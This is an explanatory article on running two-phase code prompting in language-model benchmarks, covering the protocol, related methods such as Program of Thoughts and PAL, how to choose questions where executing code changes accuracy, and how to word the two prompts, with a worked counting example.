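# Two-phase code prompting in AI benchmarks: how to run it and what its scores measure

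## What two-phase code prompting is and where it came from

Two-phase code prompting is a method for testing a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In the first phase, the model reads a question and writes a program. The evaluator runs the program and gives the output to the model, which then answers the question in the second phase. In ordinary testing, the model answers without first writing a program.

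Write *x* for the question. The protocol then has three steps:

1. From *x* and a first prompt, the model writes a program *c*.
2. A sandbox runs the program and returns the execution output, *o* = run(*c*).
3. From *x*, *c*, *o* and a second prompt, the model writes its answer, which the evaluator compares with the reference answer.

Step 1 is phase one and step 3 is phase two. The model has to choose *c* before it sees any output, and it cannot run more code after receiving *o*. The output may be a number, a table, an error message or a notice that the program ran out of time. Under a strict two-phase protocol, the model has to answer from whichever it gets.

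The sandbox in step 2 is an isolated environment, typically a container or a virtual machine, that keeps the program from affecting the rest of the computer. It also determines which libraries the program can load, how long it can run, how much memory it gets and whether it can reach the internet. The scaffold is the software around the sandbox that sends the prompts, passes the program to the sandbox and collects the answer.

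There is a small complete example in *Interpreters*, a chapter of a programming tutorial by Ought, an organisation that works on machine-assisted deliberation. The task is to multiply 578,921 days by 12,312 miles a day. Without code, the model gave 7,223,849,252 miles, a wrong answer with the right number of digits. In the version with code, the first prompt included the question, a statement that the model had a Python interpreter, and a request for an expression that would help. The model wrote the product of the two numbers, and the interpreter returned 7127675352. The second prompt repeated the question along with the expression and its result, and the model answered correctly. On a question about compound interest, the model calculated that $500 at 3.7% over 16 years would grow to more than a million dollars without code, and to the correct $894.19 with it.

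In both cases the model could set up the calculation but not carry it out. A test without code would have scored it zero on each question, and a reader of the scores might have concluded that it didn't understand interest rates. Evaluators use the term elicitation for choosing prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do, beyond what it does by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to a Python interpreter among the standard techniques, along with better prompts and picking the best of several answers. The Institute equates the improvement from elicitation techniques in general with that from five to twenty times more computing power in training. A safety evaluator who skips elicitation risks declaring a model incapable of something that a user with an interpreter could quickly get it to do.

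*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to elicit a capability to the level that suits what they want to measure. That level is not always the one that gives the highest possible score. Default settings can make a model look weaker than it is, but elicitation can also overfit, so that the score reflects tuning to particular test questions and misestimates the model in a different way. For a two-phase test, this means deciding beforehand which conditions of use the score should describe. Accuracy with one run of code is much more informative about a model that will have an interpreter in use than about one that will not.

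The natural comparison is with a model that answers without tools. It may answer directly or first write out its reasoning in ordinary language, which is called chain of thought. Chain of thought helps a great deal on problems with several steps, but the model still has to do every calculation itself, and the chance of a mistake grows with each one. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. A short Python loop performs the same fifty additions without error.

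### Three designs for giving a model code

Evaluators have combined models and interpreters in several ways, and scores from one design do not carry over to another.

In the plainest design, the program's output is the answer. The model writes *c*, the sandbox runs it, and the evaluator scores *o*. There is no second prompt, so the model has to make any judgements while it writes the program. For example, one question lists vegetables, including potatoes and a cauliflower, alongside household items such as tables and fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The model separates the two groups by writing a dictionary that contains only the vegetables, and Python then adds up the counts. This design takes only one model call per question, but the output must already have the form of an answer. If the program crashes or prints a correct number in the wrong unit, the answer is marked wrong.

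The two-phase protocol adds one more call, in which the model reads the program's output and answers the question. In this call, the model can convert a unit, match a number to one of the options in a multiple-choice question, or notice that a negative length makes no sense. It can also misread a correct result and give a wrong answer, which could not happen when the evaluator scored the output directly.

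The third design is the interleaved tool loop, in which the model may alternate between reasoning and running code many times before it answers. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) wrote such a run as a sequence *r*₁*a*₁*o*₁ … *r*ₙ, where each *r* is a stretch of reasoning, each *a* a program and each *o* its output, and the final *r* contains the answer. They introduced the format with a single round, in which the model analyses the problem, writes one program, receives the output and finishes in words. This single round is the two-phase protocol with some reasoning allowed before the code.

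More recent formal treatments show the same relation. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools (2026)* describes the situation at each turn by the question, the interaction so far and the current state of the sandbox. The model then acts in either ordinary language or code, and a code action returns an observation such as printed output or an error. The methods can be roughly ordered by the number of code executions. Unaided answering has none, the two-phase protocol has exactly one, which must come before the answer, and the loop can have many. They also differ in whether code is required, which this ordering leaves out. In most loops code is optional, so a model can answer a question correctly without running anything, whereas the two-phase protocol makes it write a program even for a question it could have answered at once.

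Most current evaluations that provide code use the loop. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in its June 2026 version lets the model think, run Python any number of times within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and submit its answer through a separate tool. The submission is a small Python function that returns the answer, so this loop ends in something close to the plainest design. The developer's prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) allows up to 20 executions during the model's reasoning. The physics benchmark *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026) ran its condition with tools as a conversation of up to ten rounds. The loop has also spread beyond question answering. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues made Python the general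 means by which a model acts on its surroundings, and the model receives results and error messages after every action.

Models usually score higher with the loop. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested one system on competition mathematics. Allowing a single block of code raised its score by 6.9 points over allowing none, and unrestricted code use raised it further, to 69.7%. An evaluator who wants the highest score a model can reach will therefore seldom stop at two phases.

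Two-phase prompting gives the evaluator more control than a loop does. In a loop, one model may run code twice on a question and another fifteen times, and one may use its turns to fix bugs while another checks an answer that was already right. These differences all affect the score, and the evaluator has to reconstruct them from the logs. With two phases, every model writes one program and sees its output once on every question, so the evaluator can change one part at a time, such as whether the model sees error messages, and measure the effect. The two-phase protocol is therefore the simplest controlled case of the loop, but its scores are a poor estimate of the best a model could do in a loop.

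### Program of Thoughts

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) brought the method into benchmark research in November 2022 with *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Ought had already published the full sequence of question, code, run and answer in a tutorial, which its *Factored Cognition* dates to September 2022, but the tutorial taught a programming technique on single examples and included no measurements.

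Chen and colleagues objected to chain of thought because one model has to both work out what to compute and do the computation. They proposed leaving the computation to Python. Their prompt opened with four to eight worked examples, each a question followed by a program, and ended with the new question. The programs worked in small steps and used descriptive variable names, for example for the number of eggs sold and the price of an egg. They could also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically, so the model could write down a cubic equation without having to solve it. Most of the experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code.

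On most of their datasets, the program's result was the final answer, as in the simplest design above. AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems, did not fit this design, so they used the program as what they described as an intermediate step. In their example, the program returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. at which two trains meet. The answer options are clock times, and adding 2.05 to 11 gives 13.05, which matches no option and could be misread as 1:05 p.m. A second prompt therefore gives the model the question and the program's result and asks it to finish the problem in words. The model converts 2.05 hours to two hours and three minutes, concludes that the trains meet at 1:03 p.m., and picks the closest option.

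This variant differs from the protocol defined above in two ways. First, the second prompt contained the question *x* and a line giving the name and value of the result *o*, but not the program that produced it, so the model could not check whether its code had solved a slightly different problem. Second, the second call was conditional in the general scheme. The worked examples taught the model to end its program with a signal to keep prompting when the result needed more reasoning, and without that signal the result became the answer. Evaluators who want every question to go through both phases have to remove this choice.

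The AQuA results, in percent of questions correct, were these:

| Model and setting | Chain of thought | Code, then a second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, one answer per question | 45.3 | 54.1 |
| Codex, majority vote over 40 answers | 52.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4, one answer per question | 72.4 | 84.4 |

Both models are several generations old, so these percentages are not a guide to what current systems score. Codex gained 8.8 points, or about 22 questions on a test of 253. Its single attempt with code did better than a vote over forty chains of thought, so repetition could not make up for the lack of an interpreter. GPT-4 gained 12 points, more than Codex, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger model must benefit less from code. GPT-4 had little room to improve on SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, where its score went from 97.0% to 97.4%.

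The cause of the gain on AQuA is hard to isolate because the condition with code introduced a program, an interpreter, different worked examples and a second prompt all at once. Chen and colleagues ran one useful control, in which an external calculator corrected the arithmetic in the chains of thought, but Codex's score on AQuA stayed at 45.3%. This could mean that arithmetic errors were not the problem and that the gain came from solving equations symbolically. Chen and colleagues instead attributed the unchanged score to the calculator's rigid post-processing, which missed many of the calculations that needed correcting, and their data do not show which explanation is right.

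Across all seven datasets, Codex averaged 56.7% with chain of thought and 68.9% with code. The largest gains, roughly 20 points each, came on two sets of questions about company finances, where the numbers run into the millions and Codex often miscalculated with chain of thought. Neither set used a second prompt. Most of the evidence in the paper that introduced the method therefore comes from programs whose output is the answer, and only AQuA tests two phases.

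### PAL

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same idea in *PAL* (program-aided language models) in the same month, slightly earlier by their own account. Their prompts could mix code with reasoning in ordinary language, which the model wrote as comments that Python ignores. The examples in the prompt showed the reasoning and the code but left out the final answers, which the interpreter would supply. On every dataset, the answer was whatever the finished program returned. They recognized that they could also run the code piece by piece in a loop, feeding the results back to the model, but for simplicity they ran it once at the end.

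PAL therefore has no phase two, which is the difference that matters for an evaluator. Gao and colleagues named two other differences. They went beyond mathematics to tasks such as counting objects and keeping track of coloured items on a table. They also reused worked examples from earlier studies where these existed, while Chen and colleagues had chosen examples for each benchmark. Reusing examples makes it harder to attribute a higher score to a lucky choice of prompt.

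On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Codex scored 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% with chain of thought, a gain of 6.4 points. Chen and colleagues, using the same model and questions but different prompts, had measured 71.6% with code and 63.1% with chain of thought, a gain of 8.5 points. The gains differ mostly because the chain-of-thought scores are 2.5 points apart, while the code scores are only 0.4 points apart.

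In a more telling experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random integer of up to seven digits and left the rest of the wording alone. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. They then compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, each with one written for the original problem and one for the large-number version. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of failure. This directly supports the elicitation argument, because the model produced a sound plan for many of these questions but the unaided score didn't reflect it.

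### What goes into the score

Both groups wanted higher accuracy, and for that purpose its source hardly matters. It matters a good deal to an evaluator, because a two-phase score mixes subject ability, coding ability and the reliability of the test setup. To answer a physics question on the energy levels of a particle in a box, for example, the model has to apply the right physics and write a program that runs and prints the right quantity. The scaffold also has to find the code in the model's reply, the sandbox has to have the libraries that the program loads, the time limit has to be long enough, the output has to reach the second prompt intact, and the scorer has to recognise a correct answer. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these failed.

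A little arithmetic shows how far the last of these can move a result. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the sandbox returns a usable output, *a* the model's accuracy on those questions and *b* its accuracy on the rest, where it has to answer from an error message or from nothing. Then

accuracy = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *b*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.9, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, so the model scores 76%. If someone rebuilds the sandbox without a library that many of the programs need, and *r* drops to 0.7 while *a* and *b* stay the same, the score falls to 68% even though the model has not changed. In a real test, *a* and *b* would probably shift too, since the programs that need the library are unlikely to be a random sample. Bugs in the model's code also lower *r*, and the evaluator can distinguish them from sandbox failures only by reading the error messages.

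The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check whether what they measure has components and, if so, to measure these separately or keep them from distorting the result. This is hard to do with code. Chen and colleagues reviewed by hand 198 answers marked wrong that Codex had produced by writing code for questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% the values were right but the calculation was wrong, and 15% had both faults. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the scoring had rejected. The cause of a wrong calculation is difficult to identify, because a program that divides by the wrong year's revenue looks the same whether the model misunderstood the financial ratio or understood it and made a mistake in writing the code.

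## Choosing questions on which running code can change the answer

An interpreter runs the procedure a model has written, but it cannot supply facts the model doesn't know or determine which procedure the question calls for. Most benchmarks mix questions that are hard to calculate with questions that are hard for other reasons. The tool gain, which is accuracy with code execution minus accuracy in a stated comparison condition on the same questions, averages over all of them. If code raises accuracy by 40 points on a quarter of the questions and lowers it by 4 points on the rest, the overall gain is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 4 = 7 points, which describes neither group. It therefore helps to identify which questions code could affect before running the benchmark.

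### What execution adds

For a single question, let *s* be the probability that the model sets the problem up correctly, with the right facts, assumptions and method. Let *e* be the probability that it then completes the work without a mistake in ordinary language, and *k* the probability that it writes a program that expresses the method faithfully and runs. If *s* is the same with and without code, then

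gain = *s* · *k* − *s* · *e* = *s*(*k* − *e*).

The gain is large only when *s* is high and *e* is well below *k*. If a question asks for the product of two very long numbers, *s* is close to 1 and *e* is close to 0, so the gain is nearly *k*. A question about a drug's side effects involves no calculation, so *e* is close to 1 and the gain is about zero at best. If the model finds the method for an olympiad problem one time in ten, the gain cannot exceed ten points, however bad the model's arithmetic is.

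| Kind of question | Example | Likely effect of running code |
|---|---|---|
| Long exact calculation | The product of two ten-digit numbers | Large gain |
| Enumeration | How many primes below 100,000 have digits that add up to 25 | Large gain |
| Filtering | Which of 400 songs meet three conditions | Large gain |
| Simulation | The length of a queue after 1,000 steps under fixed rules | Large gain |
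| Recall | Which enzyme a drug blocks | None, or a loss |
| Judgement | Whether a remark is sarcastic | None, or a loss |
| Proof | Why an equation has no solutions | Small, through checking cases |
| Choice of assumptions | Whether friction matters in a physics problem | None until the model has chosen |

Calculation, enumeration, filtering and simulation all benefit from running code for much the same reason. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that a loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas reasoning in words needs a separate step for every number. As the problem grows, the program stays the same length, but the written reasoning eventually exceeds any limit on the model's output. On 40 algorithmic tasks, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured a 31.6-point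 advantage for running code over reasoning in ordinary language.

The choice of method matters more in some subjects than in others. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared a small mathematics model with and without code on competition problems, and found substantial gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only marginal ones in geometry. Geometry problems often depend on finding the right construction, and a program that starts from the wrong one calculates the wrong quantity, even if its arithmetic is exact. A program can also run without error when the model has set the problem up incorrectly. In the same study, a version of the model trained to use code made 960 attempts at 60 problems, and 36% of its 615 wrong responses contained only code that ran without error.

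Running code can lower a model's accuracy on questions that depend mostly on knowledge. *ToolLibGen* (2025), a study of tool libraries for language models, compared chain of thought with a plain Python interpreter on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the medical questions was 55.8% with chain of thought and 48.8% with the interpreter. Two smaller models also did worse on medicine with the interpreter, and all three did worse on science and mathematics. GPT-4.1 lost 3.8 points in mathematics, so a question's subject alone is not enough to decide whether running code will help. The answer to a graduate algebra question may follow from a theorem, with nothing to compute.

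### A test for each question

An evaluator can sort questions before a run by reading each one alongside its reference solution and asking:

1. Could a competent programmer, given only the question, write a program whose output settles the answer?
2. Would the same procedure take many exact steps without a computer?
3. Can a single program finish the job within the time limit, with nobody looking at intermediate results?
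4. Would the program bypass the skill that the test is supposed to measure?

A question belongs in the main set if the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. The count of primes in the table above passes if the test is about solving problems with a computer. "What is 15% of 80?" fails because it takes one easy step. "Does *x*² − 5*y*² = 44 have infinitely many whole-number solutions?" fails because listing solutions, however long the program runs, doesn't show whether there are infinitely many. A question about a data file that the model has not seen fails because it may need one program to inspect the columns and another to do the analysis, and only one program is allowed. It would suit an interleaved tool loop.

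A few questions with nothing to compute are still useful. If accuracy drops on them, that suggests the model does worse because it must follow the tool format. An evaluator who excludes all such questions will see the method only where it is most likely to help. Evaluators should score the two groups separately and finalize the labels before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a question on which code failed was never suitable.

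For a large benchmark, a model can do the first sorting. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 512 hard competition problems from 1 (fundamentally abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm), giving it the idea of each solution along with the problem. Most ratings fell in the middle. They then compared a model that could run code with one that could not, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. The gap was widest on problems rated 4 or 5, but it was still about 9 points on those rated 2.5 or lower.

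Lin and Xu take this as evidence that code helps with abstract problems too. In one of their examples, the model guessed a value of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically on others, and then turned to a proof. However, they had given the model with code extra training in using the interpreter and compared it with the original model, so some of the 9 points may come from the training. The model could also run code repeatedly, which makes this kind of exploration easier than under a two-phase protocol. A low rating is a reason to expect a small gain from one program, but it doesn't rule out a gain.

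### Gains by kind of task

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou et al., July 2026) reports paired runs of the same tasks with and without code execution. Its 323 tasks are set in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. In a typical task, a user asks the model to add the unavailable songs among their favourites to a playlist, so the model has to find the relevant records and then change the database. The model attempts each task three times, each time with a fresh copy of the data. An attempt succeeds only if the final changes match the reference exactly.

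In the condition with code, the models received one additional tool, which ran Python programs. These programs could call the product's ordinary functions, such as searching for a song, but could not read the database directly. The tasks, data and scoring stayed the same. All 11 models in the main comparison improved, and their average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. The gains ranged from 3.1 points for Grok-4.5 to 19.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

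Zheng and colleagues also labelled each task with the capabilities that it requires. Averaged over the 11 models, the success rates in percent were:

| Capability | Without code | With code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering on several conditions | 51.94 | 62.55 | 10.61 |
| Retrieving all the relevant data | 53.55 | 63.65 | 10.11 |
| Aggregation and computation | 52.85 | 62.30 | 9.45 |
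| Carrying a change across related records | 60.08 | 68.88 | 8.80 |
| Steps that depend on earlier results | 54.11 | 62.79 | 8.68 |
| Exact decisions about thresholds and limits | 57.39 | 64.94 | 7.55 |

They conclude that code takes over computation more than reasoning. The order of the rows fits this conclusion, but only about three points separate the top row from the bottom one. One reason for the small gap may be that the labels overlap. The six categories contain 885 labels for 323 tasks, or 2.7 per task, so a task that requires a threshold decision will often require filtering too. Nearly two thirds of the threshold tasks also come from the meeting planner, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the capability from that of the product. An evaluator could get a clearer result by giving each question a single label for its main source of difficulty.

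The models could choose whether to use the code tool. On tasks where a model never ran code in its three attempts, mostly easy ones that needed few steps, its success rate was almost the same in both conditions. The average success rate rose from 52.5% to 57.7% on tasks where it used code in some attempts but not others, and the improvement was large on tasks where it used code every time. Because the models chose when to use code, these results don't show how a model would do if it had to write a program for an easy task, as a two-phase protocol requires.

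*E-Bench* uses an interleaved tool loop, so its figures do not predict two-phase scores. Code also reduced the average number of tool calls per task from about 60 to 16, because one program could replace many separate requests. Some of the gain probably comes from having less to keep track of, which would not help on a benchmark of self-contained questions.

### When a required program lowers accuracy

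A question that code can solve may still be a poor choice if the model tends to write the wrong program for it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues chose 14 tasks that a program can solve, covering mathematics, logic, robot planning and symbol manipulation (*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, ICLR 2025). Among other conditions, they told models to answer only in text or only in code, and they ran the code to get the answer.

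Their six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. All of them date from 2023 or 2024 and are now badly out of date, so the percentages below illustrate how code can fail and do not estimate how often it fails today. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, in percent of questions correct:

| Task | Text only | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38 | 100 |
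| Finding letters in a word | 71 | 100 |
| Planning a robot's path | 44 | 71 |
| Word problems with large numbers | 80 | 82 |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 91 | 79 |
| Making 24 from given integers | 23 | 5 |
| Working out a date from a short story | 88 | 64 |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57 | 30 |

Requiring code lowered accuracy on 9 of the 14 tasks for GPT-4o, and on 9 with one tie for GPT-4o mini. These losses don't show in GPT-4o's average, which was 79.9 with text and 80.3 with code after each task was scaled by its best score. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave five of the tasks to o1-preview, the most capable model in the study, and code lowered its accuracy on only one. Whether a question suits code therefore depends partly on the model, so labels made for an old model need checking again for a new one.

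Some of the losses occurred simply because the programs were hard to write. In the box-lifting task, the model is given the weights of 20 boxes and the capacities of five robots, and has to plan how to lift every box in as few steps as possible. A program has to search for combinations, follow several rules and keep track of which boxes remain. In one example, the model's program entered an infinite loop, while the text answer was at least partly right. In the formula above, *k* was lower than *e*.

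In other cases the model reasoned less well when it had to write code. In one question, Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the model must give the date one year before today. The calculation is easy for Python, and the answer is 12 September 2019. GPT-4o's program left out the 176 days, although its text answer included them. The requirement to write code lowered *s*, the chance of setting the problem up correctly. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute such errors to the stricter format of code, which leaves less room for varied reasoning. Their test design may have made the losses worse, because the program's output was the final answer and the model had no second phase in which to notice a mistake.

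The third cause, which is easy to miss in a log, is code that only restates the model's prose reasoning. A short program can find a way to make 24 from a set of integers by trying every combination of numbers and operations. The models often wrote programs that evaluated only a few expressions they had already thought of. Such a program runs and prints a number, but the interpreter does only simple arithmetic. GPT-4o scored 5% on this task when told to use code, and 88% with a longer general prompt that let it choose between code and text. The low score reflected the kind of program that the instruction produced, but a reader who saw only the 5% could have concluded that code was no use for the task.

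*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes the calculator pattern, in which the model reasons in words and uses Python for arithmetic or checking, from the algorithmic pattern, in which the program expresses the whole problem. The calculator pattern is enough for a question about compound interest, but combining four numbers to make 24 requires a search. Before a full run, an evaluator can read a dozen programs for each kind of question and check whether they contain the loop, solver or simulation that the question needs. If the programs only print a conclusion the model had already reached, the run will not measure the effect of execution.

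### Problems where code helps but is not enough

Many hard questions need both calculation and reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) collects such questions from mathematics competitions. GPT-5 labelled each problem by whether Python would be useful and whether Python alone would be sufficient. The final set contains the 1,679 problems for which it labelled Python useful but not sufficient. The proportion kept ranged from 22% of problems in a recent American school competition to 56% in a collection of harder olympiad problems.

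They gave 1,000 of these problems to seven models, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average final-answer accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini gained the most, 19.3 points, while GPT-4.1 mini lost 1.3 points. On a benchmark that scores only final answers, this would count as a modest improvement from using code.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared the reasoning only in solutions with correct final answers. They gave GPT-5 two solutions by the same model, one written with the interpreter and one without, in random order. GPT-5 rated the errors in each and chose the better solution. On average it chose the solution without code 52.4% of the time, although it chose the one with code more often for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 also recorded the types of error in each solution. With code, algebra and arithmetic mistakes became less common. In nearly all cases,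 faulty logic, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

One example asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried starting numbers up to some limit and found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. It then wrote that this strongly suggested there were no others. The answer is correct, but the search did not rule out sets starting above the limit.

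A short argument supplies the missing bound on *n*, the smallest integer. The single product is at most (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), and the other two add up to at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). The two sides can be equal only if *n*² − 3*n* − 18 ≤ 0, so *n* is at most 6. Checking the six possible starting numbers by computer then completes the proof. The model's program and one that follows this argument could print the same three sets, and a scorer who sees only the final answer would give both full marks. To test proof, the evaluator has to score the argument as well or choose other questions.

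The shift in errors may partly be a selection effect. Code lets a model reach correct answers to problems it could not have reasoned through, and its solutions to those problems are likely to have more gaps. The finding also depends heavily on GPT-5's judgement, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked in two limited ways.

To check GPT-5's sorting of the problems, two of the researchers labelled 40 questions themselves. They agreed with each other on usefulness for 92.5% of the questions and on sufficiency for the same share. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had called useful but not sufficient. In a sample of 40, that must mean 16 out of 21, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 89%. If 76.2% held for the whole collection, at least one researcher would reject the label on around 400 of the 1,679 problems. GPT-5's sorting is good enough for a first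 pass through a large benchmark, but a person should confirm the labels of any questions that will strongly affect the results.

To check the quality of reasoning, they read ten solutions per model that their automatic measures had flagged as most suspect. Code had replaced reasoning that the solution needed in 54.3% of them, so nearly half of even the most suspect cases did not have the problem. Because they read only flagged solutions, the audit does not show how many bad solutions the judge missed. A model-based judge is useful for comparing large groups of solutions and picking out ones worth reading, but on this evidence it is not reliable enough to decide whether a particular solution is sound.

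### Questions that mix computation with judgement

Some questions contain a calculation that depends on judgements Python cannot make. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. A program can easily add up the quantities, but Python has no built-in way to determine that a peach is a fruit and a violin is not.

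The method lets the model write a program that calls a function, such as `is_fruit`, without defining it. Python runs every line it can. When it reaches the undefined function, the model supplies the result and Python continues. The model classifies the objects and the interpreter counts them, giving seven.

Li and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, mainly with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. The average accuracies in percent were:

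| Method | Language tasks | Algorithmic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 74 | 71 |
| Python alone | 18 | 80 |
| Python with the model filling in | 74 | 95 |

The 18% for Python alone exaggerates the weakness of code. The prompts contained examples written for the mixed method, which encouraged the model to call functions that did not exist, and any program that failed to run counted as wrong. Comparing the other two rows is more informative. Mixing code with judgement added 24 points on algorithmic tasks and nothing on language tasks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 99% on sorting words but fell from 70% to 55% on deciding which edit of a name is humorous.

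A further experiment came closer to the two-phase protocol. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Python if that would help, ran any program it wrote, and returned the result or error message before it answered. GPT-4 scored 82% this way, compared with 78% using chain of thought. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56% with either method.

Under a strict two-phase protocol, the model can make its judgements before or after the program runs. It can write them into the program, as with the dictionary of vegetables in the earlier counting example, or it can have the program print the relevant items and judge them in phase two. If a long count or sum depends on the judgements, they need to be in the program, because the model cannot run code in phase two. If the judgement comes last, as when the model decides whether a calculated dose is safe, it fits naturally in phase two.

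These questions are worth including when the intended use involves the same mixture. They are also harder to interpret, because a wrong total could come from a wrong label or a wrong sum. Evaluators can distinguish the two if they have reference labels for the individual items. If the model marked the pepper as a fruit and then counted correctly, the error came from its judgement and not from the program.

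### When a program replaces the skill under test

Code can also make a question too easy by removing the reasoning it would otherwise require. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) gives the example of finding the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143. Without code, a person could use number theory. Since 143 is 11 × 13, they could find the remainders for 11 and 13 separately, which are 1 and 7, and combine them to get 111. In Python, `137**25 % 143` gives 111, so the model only has to write a power and a remainder in code.

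Whether this spoils the question depends on what the score is meant to measure. Brute force is a legitimate method if the evaluator wants to know what a user could accomplish with a model and an interpreter. But if the score is meant to measure knowledge of number theory, the question no longer works once code is available.

Making the numbers larger sometimes makes a question test the original skill again. A loop can add up all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, but it cannot finish if the limit is 10³⁰. The model then has to find a formula, which Python can evaluate exactly. Larger numbers don't help with the remainder question, because Python's built-in `pow` function handles enormous exponents efficiently. The evaluator should therefore try to write the easiest solution, including library calls, before assuming that a larger number rules out a shortcut.

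Asking for a different form of answer is often more effective. A search for solutions of *x*² − 5*y*² = 44 quickly finds *x* = 7, *y* = 1 and *x* = 8, *y* = 2, so asking for the smallest solution only tests the ability to write a loop. Finding a rule that generates all the solutions requires some theory, although a program can still help by producing examples to check the rule against. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) similarly allows contributors to submit questions that involve computer algebra, but not questions with a computation at their core.

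Such changes usually make a question harder for a model without code too. If a revised question is so hard that the model fails it both with and without code, the tool gain is zero and doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone. To check whether the new version still separates models that understand the subject from those that can only search, evaluators can run a small trial without code, then read the programs that produced correct answers in the runs with code.

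## Writing the two prompts

Small differences in the wording of the two prompts can determine whether the model runs any code, whether it has a chance to spot a bug, and whether the scorer can find its answer. A complete example makes these wording choices easier to follow.

### One question from start to finish

How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 10 but not by 15? A phase-one prompt for this question could read:

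```text
Write one Python program that will help you answer the question below.
Do not answer the question yet.
Put the program in a single fenced Python block and write nothing after it.
The program will run once, for at most 30 seconds. You will see only what
it prints, so print every value you need, with a label.
```

Question: How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 10
but not by 15?
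```

This program does the job:

```python
either = [n for n in range(1, 1001) if n % 6 == 0 or n % 10 == 0]
kept = [n for n in either if n % 15 != 0]
print("divisible by 6 or 10:", len(either))
print("of these, divisible by 15:", len(either) - len(kept))
print("remaining:", len(kept))
```

The sandbox returns three lines:

```text
divisible by 6 or 10: 233
of these, divisible by 15: 33
remaining: 200
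```

The scaffold then fills in the phase-two prompt:

```text
Question: How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 10
but not by 15?

Your program:
[the program]

Its output:
[the three printed lines]

The program may contain a mistake. Check that it answers the question as
asked. If you think the output is wrong, give the answer you think is right.
You cannot run more code. End with one line of the form "Answer: N", where
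N is a whole number.
```

The model should finish with "Answer: 200", which is easy to confirm by hand. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, and 33 numbers are multiples of both, which leaves 166 + 100 − 33 = 233. Any of these that is also divisible by 15 is a multiple of 30, and there are 33 of those, so the answer is 233 − 33 = 200.

Two common mistakes give wrong answers here. If the model writes `range(1, 1000)`, the program leaves out 1,000 and the count is 199. If the model puts all three conditions on one line without brackets, as in `n % 6 == 0 or n % 10 == 0 and n % 15 != 0`, Python applies the `and` first and the count is 233. Neither program produces an error message, so only a check in phase two can catch the mistake.

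### Phase one: asking for a program

If the prompt makes code optional, the model may not write any. Models often skip code on easy tasks, as the *E-Bench* results showed, and some skip it on hard ones too. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, two Qwen3 models trained for long reasoning could use Python on a set of hard competition problems. They called it an average of 0.07 and 0.00 times per attempt, and their accuracy was 4 and 8 points lower than in runs with no tool. A tool gain calculated from these runs would be negative, but it wouldn't measure the effect of running code, because the models ran almost none.

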